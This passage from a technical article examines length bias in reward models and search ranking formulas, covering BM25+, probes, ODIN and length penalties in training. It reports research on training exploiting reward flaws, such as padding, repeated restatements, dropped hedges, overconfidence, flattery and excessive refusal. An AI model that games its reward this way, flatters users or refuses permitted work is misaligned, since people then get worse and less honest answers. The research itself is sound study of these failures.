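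*An Exam-based Evaluation Approach Beyond Traditional Relevance Judgments* (2024) notes that matching facts to text is also difficult because an answer can express a fact in many ways.

| Measure | Cost | How to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or characters | Almost nothing | Drop explanations and write in fragments |
| Distinct words or entropy power | Almost nothing | Use synonyms or add unrelated vocabulary |
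| Listed facts, with an allowance | A list for each prompt and a check of each answer | Guess the list and cram in likely facts |

Token count is the practical choice for correcting large numbers of rewards, as long as the comparison is between answers to the same prompt. It doesn't separate padding from coverage, but its errors are easy to predict. Counting distinct words is less useful for answers than it was for documents, because chatbots usually pad by restating a point in new words, which raises the count just as added coverage would. It is still an easy way to catch answers that repeat themselves word for word.

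Facts come closest to what a reader wants from an informative answer, but facts per word is a poor score by itself. A ten-word answer with one fact has a higher ratio than a 75-word answer with four, so best-of-N selection would favour fragments. The TREC formula avoids this by capping precision at 1 and scoring recall separately.

Checking the facts in every answer is usually too expensive. Checking 16 answers to each of 500 prompts takes 8,000 judge calls, even if each call covers the whole list of facts. A sample is enough to tell whether longer answers to a given type of prompt usually contain more of the listed facts.

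Where a fact list exists, a reward correction could penalize only the characters beyond the allowance. At 0.001 points per character, the concise answer in the example would lose nothing, the fuller one 0.5 points and the padded one 0.8. A penalty on total length would take 1.2 points from each of the two long answers. Penalizing only the excess would suit factual questions and reports, but not a story or a letter of condolence, for which nobody can write a sensible list of required facts.

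## Avoid overcorrection: long texts that deserve their score

Correcting for length can introduce a new length bias. Length normalization improved BM25's results in the 1990s, but Lv and Zhai (*Lower-Bounding Term Frequency Normalization*, 2011) showed that BM25's formula penalizes very long documents too heavily. They repeated a comparison by Amit Singhal and colleagues on WT10G, a collection of about 1.7 million web pages, which they grouped by length into bins of 5,000. BM25 retrieved the longest pages much less often than their relevance warranted.

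WT10G's judgments come from pooling, which can favour long documents, so the plot may exaggerate the gap. But the fault also follows from the formula alone.

### How a match in a long document loses its value

Lv and Zhai multiply every BM25 weight by k1 + 1, which leaves the ranking unchanged. With k1 at 1.2, a word that occurs once in a document of average length then has a weight of exactly 1, before the idf. Now take a document 50 times the average length, with b at 0.75. Its length factor is 0.25 + 0.75 × 50, or 37.75, and the weight of a single occurrence is

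2.2 / (1.2 × 37.75 + 1) = 0.05

A document that lacks a query word scores 0 for that word, and a very long document that contains it scores hardly higher.

One mention in a book-length text is weak evidence, so a low weight may seem fair. The trouble appears when a query has several words. Lv and Zhai propose two rules that any reasonable formula should obey:

- **New word.** Two documents have equal scores for a query. If someone adds a word to the query that only one of them contains, that document should rank higher, however long it is.
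- **Coverage.** A query has two equally informative words, and two documents with equal scores contain only the first. One document then gains the second word, and the other gains another occurrence of the first. The document that now contains both words should rank higher.

BM25 always satisfies the new-word rule, because a match adds to the score at any document length, but it violates the coverage rule for long documents. Suppose the query is "computer virus". Document A is of average length and mentions "computer" once, while document B is nine times as long and mentions it seven times. Both score 1. Adding "virus" to B raises its score to 1.23, but adding a second "computer" to A raises its score to 1.38, so A ranks first even though it never mentions viruses.

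When A is of average length and mentions the word once, BM25 obeys the coverage rule only if B is shorter than

((2 × k1 + 2) / (k1² × b) + 1) × average length

With k1 at 1.2 and b at 0.75, the limit is about 5.1 times the average length. Raising either parameter lowers the limit. On WT10G, the limit is 14.3 times the average with the best settings for short queries (k1 = 1.0, b = 0.3) and 3.5 times with the best settings for long queries (k1 = 2.0, b = 0.6). Longer queries need a stronger correction, which also wrongly penalizes more documents.

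### The lower bound in BM25+

Lv and Zhai's remedy, BM25+, adds a constant δ to the weight of every query word that a document contains:

( (k1 + 1) × tf / (k1 × length factor + tf) + δ ) × idf

A missing word still adds nothing to the score, so δ is the minimum gap between a match and no match. The coverage rule holds at every length if δ is at least k1 / (k1 + 2), which is 0.375 when k1 is 1.2. That fraction is always below 1, so the recommended δ = 1 is enough for any k1.

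| Document length | One match, BM25 | One match, BM25+ |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 times average | 0.38 | 1.38 |
| 10 times average | 0.21 | 1.21 |
| 50 times average | 0.05 | 1.05 |

In the example, B now scores 3.23 after gaining "virus", and A scores 2.38 after gaining a second "computer".

The next table gives average precision with δ fixed at 1. Lv and Zhai tuned k1 and b for each formula on half of the queries and tested on the other half, so a better choice of b can't account for the gains.

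| Collection | Short queries, BM25 | Short queries, BM25+ | Long queries, BM25 | Long queries, BM25+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT10G (web) | 0.1879 | 0.1927 | 0.1745 | 0.1841 |
| WT2G (web) | 0.3104 | 0.3178 | 0.2484 | 0.2565 |
| Terabyte (web) | 0.2931 | 0.2997 | 0.2234 | 0.2339 |
| Robust04 (news) | 0.2544 | 0.2548 | 0.2260 | 0.2275 |

On the web collections, the gains were 2% to 3% for short queries and 3% to 6% for long ones, all statistically significant. The gain was under 1% on the news collection, where document lengths vary much less. The share of relevant documents in the top ten changed little and sometimes fell slightly, so most of the benefit came further down the ranking.

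The same repair helped other formulas more when they broke the rules more severely. PL2 can give a very long document a negative weight for a word it contains, which ranks it below a document without the word. Adding a lower bound raised PL2's average precision on long queries by 7% to 11%. Pivoted normalization gained almost nothing. At its best slope on WT10G, 0.05, it breaks the coverage rule only for documents more than 19 times the average length. Checking whether a correction breaks a rule in practice can therefore prevent an unnecessary repair.

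### Correcting a scorer twice

A correction can also go too far if the scorer already corrects for length. *An analysis on document length retrieval trends in language modeling smoothing* (Losada and Azzopardi, 2007) studies two scorers that rank documents by how likely their word frequencies are to produce the query. Both scorers must give some probability to words missing from a document, or a single missing query word would reduce its score to zero. They base that probability on how often the word appears in the whole collection, a step called smoothing.

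Jelinek-Mercer smoothing takes the same share of every document's word probabilities from the collection, such as 50%. Dirichlet smoothing takes a share of μ / (document length + μ), where μ is a constant set by trial. With μ at 2,000, that share is 80% for a 500-word document and 20% for an 8,000-word document. The resulting Dirichlet formula includes a length penalty and so normalizes for length, while Jelinek-Mercer smoothing has no separate control for this.

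Losada and Azzopardi plotted length curves for Dirichlet and Jelinek-Mercer smoothing. Dirichlet smoothing had its best average precision at about the setting where its retrieval pattern was closest to the relevance pattern. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, at its best settings, retrieved documents that were too short. They then gave both scorers a length prior, which makes each document's starting probability proportional to its length. The table shows each scorer's best average precision.

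| Collection and queries | Jelinek-Mercer | With prior | Dirichlet | With prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8, short | 0.237 | 0.248 | 0.251 | 0.252 |
| TREC-8, long | 0.255 | 0.263 | 0.252 | 0.245 |
| Aquaint, short | 0.152 | 0.189 | 0.200 | 0.184 |
| Aquaint, long | 0.187 | 0.200 | 0.215 | 0.209 |

The prior improved Jelinek-Mercer smoothing in all four rows. It harmed Dirichlet smoothing in three, because it made Dirichlet smoothing retrieve documents longer than the relevant ones. Aquaint's pool contained unusually long documents, so its judgments may exaggerate the benefit to Jelinek-Mercer smoothing. Those judgments can't explain the harm to Dirichlet smoothing, since they favor long documents.

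The table also understates that harm, because it allows μ to change. For short queries on Aquaint, adding the prior with μ left at 2,000 lowered average precision from 0.200 to 0.160. Reducing μ to 100 strengthened the built-in penalty, which canceled part of the prior and raised average precision to 0.184. Retuning can therefore hide some of the harm from a redundant correction, but here the score was still lower than without the prior.

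Reward models can also be overcorrected, because their developers may already have removed a preference for length. For example, Huang and colleagues' fixed penalty biased Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM against long answers.

### Reward models that penalize correct long answers

The mathematics test by Fein and colleagues shows how large this overcorrection can be. The table gives the share of questions on which each reward model scored a short or long correct answer above an incorrect one. The last two columns show the results after a repair the researchers call a probe.

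| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Short, after probe | Long, after probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish short correct answers from incorrect ones, so its 83.7% on the long answers reflects a bias toward length. The four newer models did well on short answers but scored 7 to 25 points lower when the correct answer was longer. AllenAI-Llama-8B did little better than chance.

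The newer models' curated training data is a plausible cause, but Fein and colleagues didn't train the same model with and without it. Even if the rewriting made some answers clumsier, a clumsy correct solution should score higher than a wrong one. This fault doesn't show in the pooled correlations, which were positive for all five models.

### Removing the length direction

Like CIRM, the probe changes the model's activations, but it removes one direction from all of them together instead of resetting selected neurons.

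1. Run the short and long correct answers through the reward model. Record the final-layer activations at the last token of each answer, just before the model computes the reward.
2. Subtract the average for the short answers from the average for the long ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction p.
3. For a new answer with activations h, compute the reward from h − (p·h)p, which is h without the part that points along p.

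The final step from activations to reward is usually a weighted sum, so one procedure can correct both kinds of bias without anyone having to choose a sign or a slope. Suppose a long answer has a value of 3 along p and a short answer has a value of 1. If the reward layer gives p a weight of −0.5, the long answer loses 1.5 points and the short one loses 0.5, so removing p raises the long answer by 1 point relative to the short one. If the weight is +0.5, removing p lowers the long answer by 1 point relative to the short one.

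On RewardBench 2, the probe lowered DeBERTa's pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. The correlation for AllenAI-Llama-8B rose from 0.369 to 0.441, which is the right direction because that model had penalized long answers.

The probe reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The two Skywork 8B models lost no accuracy, AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, and DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. Fein and colleagues considered a drop of less than 5 points acceptable, which is generous given that about 5 points separate the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. AllenAI-Llama-8B gained 19 points on long correct answers in exchange for its 2-point loss on RewardBench 2.

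One direction doesn't always capture everything a model represents about length. Fein and colleagues removed a single direction, then trained a classifier to tell long answers from short ones using what remained. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the classifier ranked a random long answer above a random short one 51% of the time, which is almost chance. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, it still did so 77% of the time.

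The direction can also reflect more than padding. The long answers explained more, so removing the direction removes some credit for explaining. This matters little on a mathematics problem with one right answer, but could matter more for open-ended questions. When Fein and colleagues moved to open-ended prompts for best-of-N selection, they built a new probe from answers to such prompts.

### How training against length can overshoot

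Many attempts to remove length bias during training aim for a reward that is unrelated to length. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. Its reward model has two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and learns to predict people's preferences from their sum. One additional training term increases the length output's correlation with the number of tokens and reduces the quality output's. Another keeps the two outputs from using the same direction in the network. After training, developers discard the length output and use the quality output as the reward.

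In the test data, people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. The quality score's correlation with length was close to zero, at −0.03, and overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The average conceals two opposite changes:

| Pairs | Ordinary reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| People preferred the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

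By these figures, the ordinary model chose the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and *ODIN* in about 73%. People chose it in 66%, so ODIN didn't overshoot on this test. But ODIN calculated its correlation across answers to different prompts, so with other data the same target could produce a model that favours the shorter of two answers to the same prompt. ODIN's improvement also came with more mistakes on pairs where the longer answer deserved to win, and a stronger correction for length would add to them.

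Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that earlier corrections lowered reward models' accuracy because they ignored the legitimate influence of length on preferences. Their alternative lets the influence of length vary with the question, so a reward model can favour a longer answer when the question asks for an explanation than when it asks for a date. This is closer to the search method, which tries to match how relevance varies with length rather than remove the effect of length entirely.

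A uniform length penalty works against users who ask for a long answer. *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses requests that state a desired length as training data. Ordinary preference training compares two answers to the same prompt, while response-conditioned training compares two prompts for the same answer. For example, a 150-word answer fits a prompt that asks for at most 200 words better than one that asks for at most 100. Because the answer is the same in both cases, the model can't get the comparison right by favouring long or short answers and has to relate the length to the request.

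Cai and colleagues report that the method reduces length bias and improves adherence to length instructions across several models and datasets. It doesn't assume that extra length is always bad. But most prompts don't mention length, and a model that has learned to check a word limit still has to judge how much detail an ordinary question needs.

### A floor for correct answers

Developers who train reasoning models sometimes add an explicit reward for brevity. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a case where this led to an overcorrection resembling BM25's. A correct solution earned 1 if it was no longer than the median correct solution to the same problem and 0.5 if it was longer, while a wrong solution earned 0. The overcorrection occurred even though every correct solution earned more than every wrong one.

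The training algorithm, however, compares each reward with the average for the group of solutions. Suppose 12 of 16 solutions are correct, six short and six long. The average reward is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5) / 16, or 0.56. The long correct solutions earn 0.5, which is below average, so training makes them less likely. With 8 correct solutions, again half of them long, the average is only 0.375 and the long ones stay above it. With this even split, long correct solutions fall below the average once more than two thirds of the group is correct. The penalty therefore discouraged long correct solutions most on problems that the model already solved most of the time.

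*Think Twice* sets any below-average training signal for a correct solution to zero, so training no longer penalizes long correct solutions. It still rewards short correct solutions and penalizes wrong ones. BM25+ similarly gives each match a minimum score, however long the document is.

A brevity reward can also backfire if it applies to incorrect answers. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compared rewarding brevity in all answers with rewarding it only in correct ones. The second method gave higher accuracy and shorter outputs. Under the first, a short wrong answer could earn about as much as a long correct one, which weakened the incentive to shorten correct answers.

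For a learned reward, the corresponding safeguard is a cap on the length penalty. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that the reward from an uncorrected reward model rises little beyond roughly 100 tokens. A linear penalty keeps growing past that point. At 0.01 points per token, a 500-token answer loses 4 more points than a 100-token answer, even though its extra length may have earned it almost no additional reward. Capping the penalty at its value for 100 tokens would avoid this.

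### Tests for a judge or reward model

Lv and Zhai's rules don't need relevance judgments, because the change to the document determines which result is right. The same idea works for answers if someone knows which facts a prompt requires. The first two tests below adapt the search rules, the third comes from Fein and colleagues' experiment, and the last guards against a scorer that passes by rewarding every addition.

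| Test | Change or comparison | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| New fact | Add a missing required fact to a long answer | The score rises |
| Coverage | Add a missing required fact to a long answer, and an equally long restatement to a short one | The fact adds more than the restatement |
| Correctness | Compare short and long correct answers with the same wrong answer | Both win equally often |
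| Padding | Add a restatement to a long answer | The score doesn't rise |

The new-fact test should cover only facts that the prompt requires, because an optional detail may not be worth the reader's time. The added sentence should be a plain statement, not a caveat. Fein and colleagues found that opening a correct answer with an expression of uncertainty lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, so a caveat could fail the test for reasons unrelated to length.

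It helps to run each test at several starting lengths, such as 100, 300 and 900 words. With 400 prompts and a pass rate near 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 points. A pass rate that falls steadily as answers get longer suggests overcorrection, though an LLM judge may also have missed one sentence among many. Asking the judge separately whether the answer contains the fact can distinguish the two. If it finds the fact but still doesn't prefer the fuller answer, a missed sentence is not the cause.

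A reward model gives a number, so the coverage test can compare the two increases directly. An LLM judge's grades from 1 to 10 are often too coarse to register one fact, so it is better to show the judge the versions with and without the fact side by side, in both orders, and count how often it picks the fuller one. With this method, the coverage test needs a long and a short answer that the judge rated as equal before the additions.

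These tests can also help set the strength of a correction. A penalty of 0.001 points per character deducts 0.12 points for a 120-character sentence. Suppose that sentence states a required fact, for which a reward model adds 0.20 points in a 100-word answer but only 0.10 in a 900-word answer. After the penalty, including the fact still raises the short answer's score but lowers the long one's. A penalty of 0.0005 points per character would halve the deduction to 0.06, so the fact would raise both scores. The padding test would then show whether the weaker penalty still discourages repetition.

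## Test the corrected scorer on the answers it selects and trains

The tests at the end of the previous section use prepared texts. These work fairly well for search, because the documents in a collection mostly stay the same whichever formula ranks them. But training a language model on a reward shifts its answers toward those that score higher. After a few hundred training steps, the scorer is grading answers unlike the ones used to measure its length bias.

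The closest parallel in search is a web page written to exploit the ranking formula, for example with the copying trick that Cummins warned about. A site owner has to guess the formula and wait for the engine to revisit the page, whereas a model in training gets a score for every answer it writes. The mathematics network of Li and colleagues scored 1,024 solutions at every step, or about 300,000 over 300 steps. Even a small error in the score has many chances to affect what the model learns.

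### Best-of-64 re-tests

Best-of-N selection is an easy first test because it requires no training. Lamparth and colleagues ran it on AlpacaEval and GSM8K with the five reward models whose within-prompt correlations appeared earlier, again using 64 answers per prompt. They selected each model's highest-scoring answer without correction, then repeated the selection with each of two corrections. Huang and colleagues' regression calibration subtracts a fitted curve of reward against length, and the probe removes a length direction from the model's activations. Lamparth and colleagues fitted both corrections on separate prompts.

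The table gives the correlation between reward and length, ignoring its sign and averaged over the five reward models.

| Correlation | Uncorrected | Calibration | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, AlpacaEval | 0.316 | 0.037 | – |
| Within prompts, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Within prompts, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |

Calibration removed nearly all of the bias by the pooled measure, but the bias grew slightly within prompts, where best-of-N selection makes its choice. After calibration, four of the five reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval, but all five favoured longer ones on GSM8K. This is probably because the calibration fits one curve to all prompts. Hard mathematics problems tend to get long answers with low rewards, so the fitted curve falls with length, and subtracting it gives long answers a bonus.

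The next table compares the quality of the answers each model selected with and without the correction. It gives the win rate of the corrected model's choices after AlpacaEval's adjustment for length, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, probe | GSM8K accuracy, uncorrected | GSM8K accuracy, calibration | GSM8K accuracy, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
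| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Calibration helped two models on AlpacaEval, harmed two and barely changed one. Its largest effect was on AllenAI-Llama-8B, which lost 3.6 points on GSM8K, or about 29 questions. The probe raised the win rate of four models, but on GSM8K it improved only DeBERTa noticeably.

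AllenAI-Llama-8B also shows that a smaller within-prompt correlation doesn't guarantee better choices. The probe moved this model's correlation on AlpacaEval from −0.061 to −0.011, but the corrected choices lost to the uncorrected ones more often than they won. In the controlled test by Fein and colleagues, the same method raised the model's accuracy on padded correct answers by 19 points, but best-of-64 accuracy on GSM8K didn't rise, probably because few of the 64 candidates were as long as the padded answers.

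The comparison between the two methods is less decisive than it looks in the tables. Lamparth and Fein developed the probe, so they were comparing their own method with another group's. They ran the calibration at its standard strength without tuning it for each reward model. Most of the win rates are also within two points of 50%, and the adjusted win rate still varies with length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which changing only the requested length moved one model's adjusted win rate between 23% and 29%.

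### A length penalty in training

Best-of-N selection can only pick from what the starting model already writes. To see what a correction does in training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, here four, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four models for 600 steps at each penalty.

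These are strong penalties. At about four characters per token, 8 points per 100 tokens is 0.02 points per character, twenty times the common fixed penalty of 0.001. The comparison is rough because reward models differ in scale.

After training, the models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 1,000 free-text questions from TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. For each TriviaQA answer, the model also stated the probability that it was right.

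| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and MMLU accuracy held steady, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points and the model became slightly more confident. Someone who checked only answer length and MMLU would have approved the correction. Training without a penalty changed neither TriviaQA accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. The size of the loss is uncertain, but the 95% range for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty (0.29 to 0.52) lies entirely below the range without a penalty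 (0.53 to 0.58).

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They think the penalty removed the benefit of longer answers, so training exploited another trait that the reward model scores highly, in this case confidence. Dropping hedges is a plausible mechanism, because it would shorten answers, which reduces the length penalty, and also raise the reward model's score. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models, including the one used here, scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt.

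The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but mostly because accuracy fell by 15 points; confidence rose by only 4. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after training, or whether the model declined to answer more often. They also used only one reward model, one starting model and one set of training prompts.

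Training with a length penalty could also strengthen other unwanted traits. The same researchers analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit users who had asked whether they were in the wrong and whom other users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, they found that answers endorsing the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery, although in the training experiment the models gave way to a user's objections about as often with the penalty as without it. Lamparth and colleagues also cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three models with a length penalty and a different reward model. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was excessive refusal.

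### Why a fixed test set can't settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always tell a removed bias from a relocated one. The proof starts from the best possible outcome of RLHF with a divergence penalty β:

probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(reward / β)

The result therefore depends as much on the starting model's tendencies as on the reward. If its longer answers are usually more confident, rewarding length will also raise confidence, even if the reward model doesn't score confidence.

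The proof uses a simple case. Each answer has three traits, which can stand for length, confidence and quality. All three follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The flawed reward is length + confidence + quality, the true reward is quality alone, and the correction subtracts length. Training on a reward shifts a trait's average by the trait's covariance with that reward, divided by β. Removing length from the reward therefore has these effects:

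change in average confidence = −(correlation of length with confidence) / β

change in average quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

Both correlations refer to the starting model's answers. Here are four starting models, with β set to 1:

| Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
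| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improved, but another trait moved |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set, both versions of the reward and the true reward are the same in all four rows. Any benchmark score based on them must be the same too, even if the benchmark's developers know the true quality of every test answer. Adding test answers or traits to the benchmark doesn't help, because the outcome depends on the starting model, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

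The third row counts as relocation even though confidence falls, because the definition covers movement in either direction. If the correlation between length and confidence were −0.5, confidence would rise by 0.5 instead. This rise would match the training experiment if the starting model's longer answers contained more hedges.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum in the formula, which real training only approaches. It also assumes that the test answers come from a source other than the starting model. A developer who tests on the starting model's answers and knows β can estimate the averages after training by weighting each answer by exp(reward / β). This works poorly when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, since the sample will contain few of them. Most importantly, the theorem shows only that such starting models can exist, not how common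 they are.

Fixed tests are still somewhat informative. Wen and colleagues (2025), whose experiment Lamparth and colleagues describe, trained ten reward models on data with varying amounts of label noise. They compared each model's accuracy on RewardBench with how well the answers it selected and the models it trained scored on another reward model, which served as the true reward. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. A benchmark score can therefore rule out poor scorers, but it doesn't predict these results closely enough to approve a particular correction.

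Fixed tests also don't measure the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves the rankings unchanged, so the accuracy scores stay the same. In training, however, it has the same effect as doubling β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point. A correction can therefore look gentler in training than it is if it shrinks the spread of rewards, or harsher if it widens the spread.

Lamparth and colleagues state in their second theorem that measuring quality and the other unwanted traits in the optimized models' answers, before and after the correction, is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. Applying the theorem is harder, because someone has to measure true quality and list the unwanted traits in advance, and optimization pressure can still shift to a trait missing from the list.

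### What earlier studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, not all of them about length. None reported enough to show that it had removed one bias without changing another.

| Evidence on selected or trained answers | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but other traits were not adequately measured | 12 |
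| No separate measurement of the correction's effect on quality | 13 |

The calibration and the probe are among the five because of the best-of-64 re-tests, not their developers' own results. Another of the five, which Prasann Singhal and colleagues tried in 2023, balances the training data so that preferred answers aren't longer on average. On WebGPT, balancing changed the correlation between reward and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* later tested balancing in a full training run. The resulting model won 25% of comparisons with an ordinary RLHF model and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 before RLHF.

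The group of twelve includes ODIN, the response-conditioned training by Cai and colleagues, and the rewritten training pairs by Kim and colleagues. Their gains may well be real, but their evaluations would have missed a change like the one in the TriviaQA experiment, because no work in the survey measured confidence in the trained model's answers. Most of the works predate the standard, so failing it reflects the field's habits more than any fault in these methods.

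### How the strength of a correction steers length

In a September 2026 study, Li and colleagues varied the strength of a correction and trained on the result. Before any correction, their network's average score fell steeply as length increased.

Much of that fall occurred because longer solutions were less often correct. Among the shortest solutions, correct ones scored 0.92 on average and incorrect ones 0.37. If those two averages had held at every length, the drop in accuracy to 14% would have lowered the overall average from 0.88 to 0.14 × 0.92 + 0.86 × 0.37, or about 0.45. The actual average fell to 0.13, so by this rough calculation the drop in accuracy explains a little over half of the fall. The rest is length bias, and among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length had a correlation of −0.43.

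Li and colleagues then trained four language models on the score, each with a different amount of length correction. They measured a correction's strength by how much it varied among eight solutions to one problem, as a percentage of the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. At a strength of 56%, the correction typically differed between solutions by more than half that gap. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems on which the starting model scored 21.2%.

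| Strength | Training steps | Change in length | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Answer length rose steadily with the strength of the correction. The runs lasted for different numbers of steps, so their exact figures aren't directly comparable, but the shift from shorter to longer answers is clear. A strength of about 20% would have kept length roughly constant, but the two runs on either side of it gained little accuracy at their best and finished close to or below where they started. Stable length is therefore not enough to show that a correction works.

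The usual warning signs didn't reveal the decline in the 56% run. The average score stayed within 0.075 of the true share of correct solutions, the variety of the model's outputs hardly changed, and word-for-word repetition stayed at about 1%. But solutions kept restating their answer in slightly different words, from 1.8 times per solution at the start to 68 times near the end. Held-out accuracy correlated much more strongly with the number of restatements (−0.87) than with length (−0.51). These restatements are verbosity in Robertson and Walker's sense, which a token count captures only partly.

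Converting the corrected score to pass or fail kept length within 13% of its starting value, even though the correction's strength was 91%. But the threshold became less accurate as the model changed. At the start of training, the network passed 0.5 to 1 percentage point more solutions than were correct, and by step 300 the excess was 4.5 to 5.4 points. The network didn't get noticeably worse at ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones, so refitting the threshold partway through would probably have been enough.

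Another of their experiments shows that a prepared test can mislead. They tested whether the network could score solutions limited to 1,024 tokens. When they cut existing long solutions off at that point, 88% of those the network passed were correct. When the model generated new solutions under the limit, only 21% of those the network passed were correct. Training under the limit raised the share of training problems solved from 5.5% to 19.3%, but held-out accuracy with a normal limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

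### A test procedure

The following procedure combines Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations with the length curves from search.

1. Choose at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one and harm another. Set aside prompts that played no part in fitting the correction.
2. Sample the same 64 answers per prompt for both versions of the scorer, and let each select its favourites. Plot the lengths of the selected answers against the lengths of the good ones, by length rank within each prompt.
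3. Compare the quality of the two sets of selected answers, using a measure that the scorer had no part in. Checkable answers are best. Otherwise, use people or a judge with different instructions and a different underlying model.
4. Run a short training experiment from each starting model, with and without the correction, using about four random seeds for each. Keep all other settings the same, and report the standard deviation of the rewards before and after the correction.
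5. Measure the trained models at several checkpoints. Include free-text accuracy as well as multiple-choice accuracy, stated confidence, agreement with mistaken users, refusals, formatting and restatement of the same point.

Step 2 uses the 1996 method of Amit Singhal and colleagues, who judged a scorer by the items it selected. Their work has no counterpart to steps 4 and 5 because their documents didn't change when the formula did. One plot was therefore enough for them, but a developer has to redraw the curves with fresh answers as training proceeds.

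The selection test needs many questions to detect small losses in accuracy. If one scorer selects a correct answer and the other an incorrect one on 10% of questions, a test with 800 questions gives a 95% range of about ±2.2 points around the difference in accuracy between the corrected and uncorrected scorers. That is enough to detect a loss like AllenAI-Llama-8B's 3.6 points, but reliably measuring a one-point loss takes nearly 4,000 questions.

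The developer should also decide in advance which results will stop the work:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Selected answers get worse by more than the margin of error | Stop before training and try a weaker correction |
| Quality holds, but confidence, flattery or another unwanted trait increases | Don't deploy the scorer until a new version passes on that trait too |
| The correction passes with one starting model and fails with another | Use it only with the model that passed |
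| Reward rises while held-out quality falls | End the run and return to the best earlier checkpoint |
| Length keeps moving away from that of good answers | Pause, refit the correction on current answers, or cap the reward |

When quality falls, the developer can repeat the experiment with a quarter, a half and three quarters of the correction to help find the reason. If one of these beats the uncorrected scorer, the full correction was too strong and the weaker one may be usable. If none does, the correction is probably removing something useful along with the bias, and the developer needs a different measure of length or a correction fitted with quality labels.
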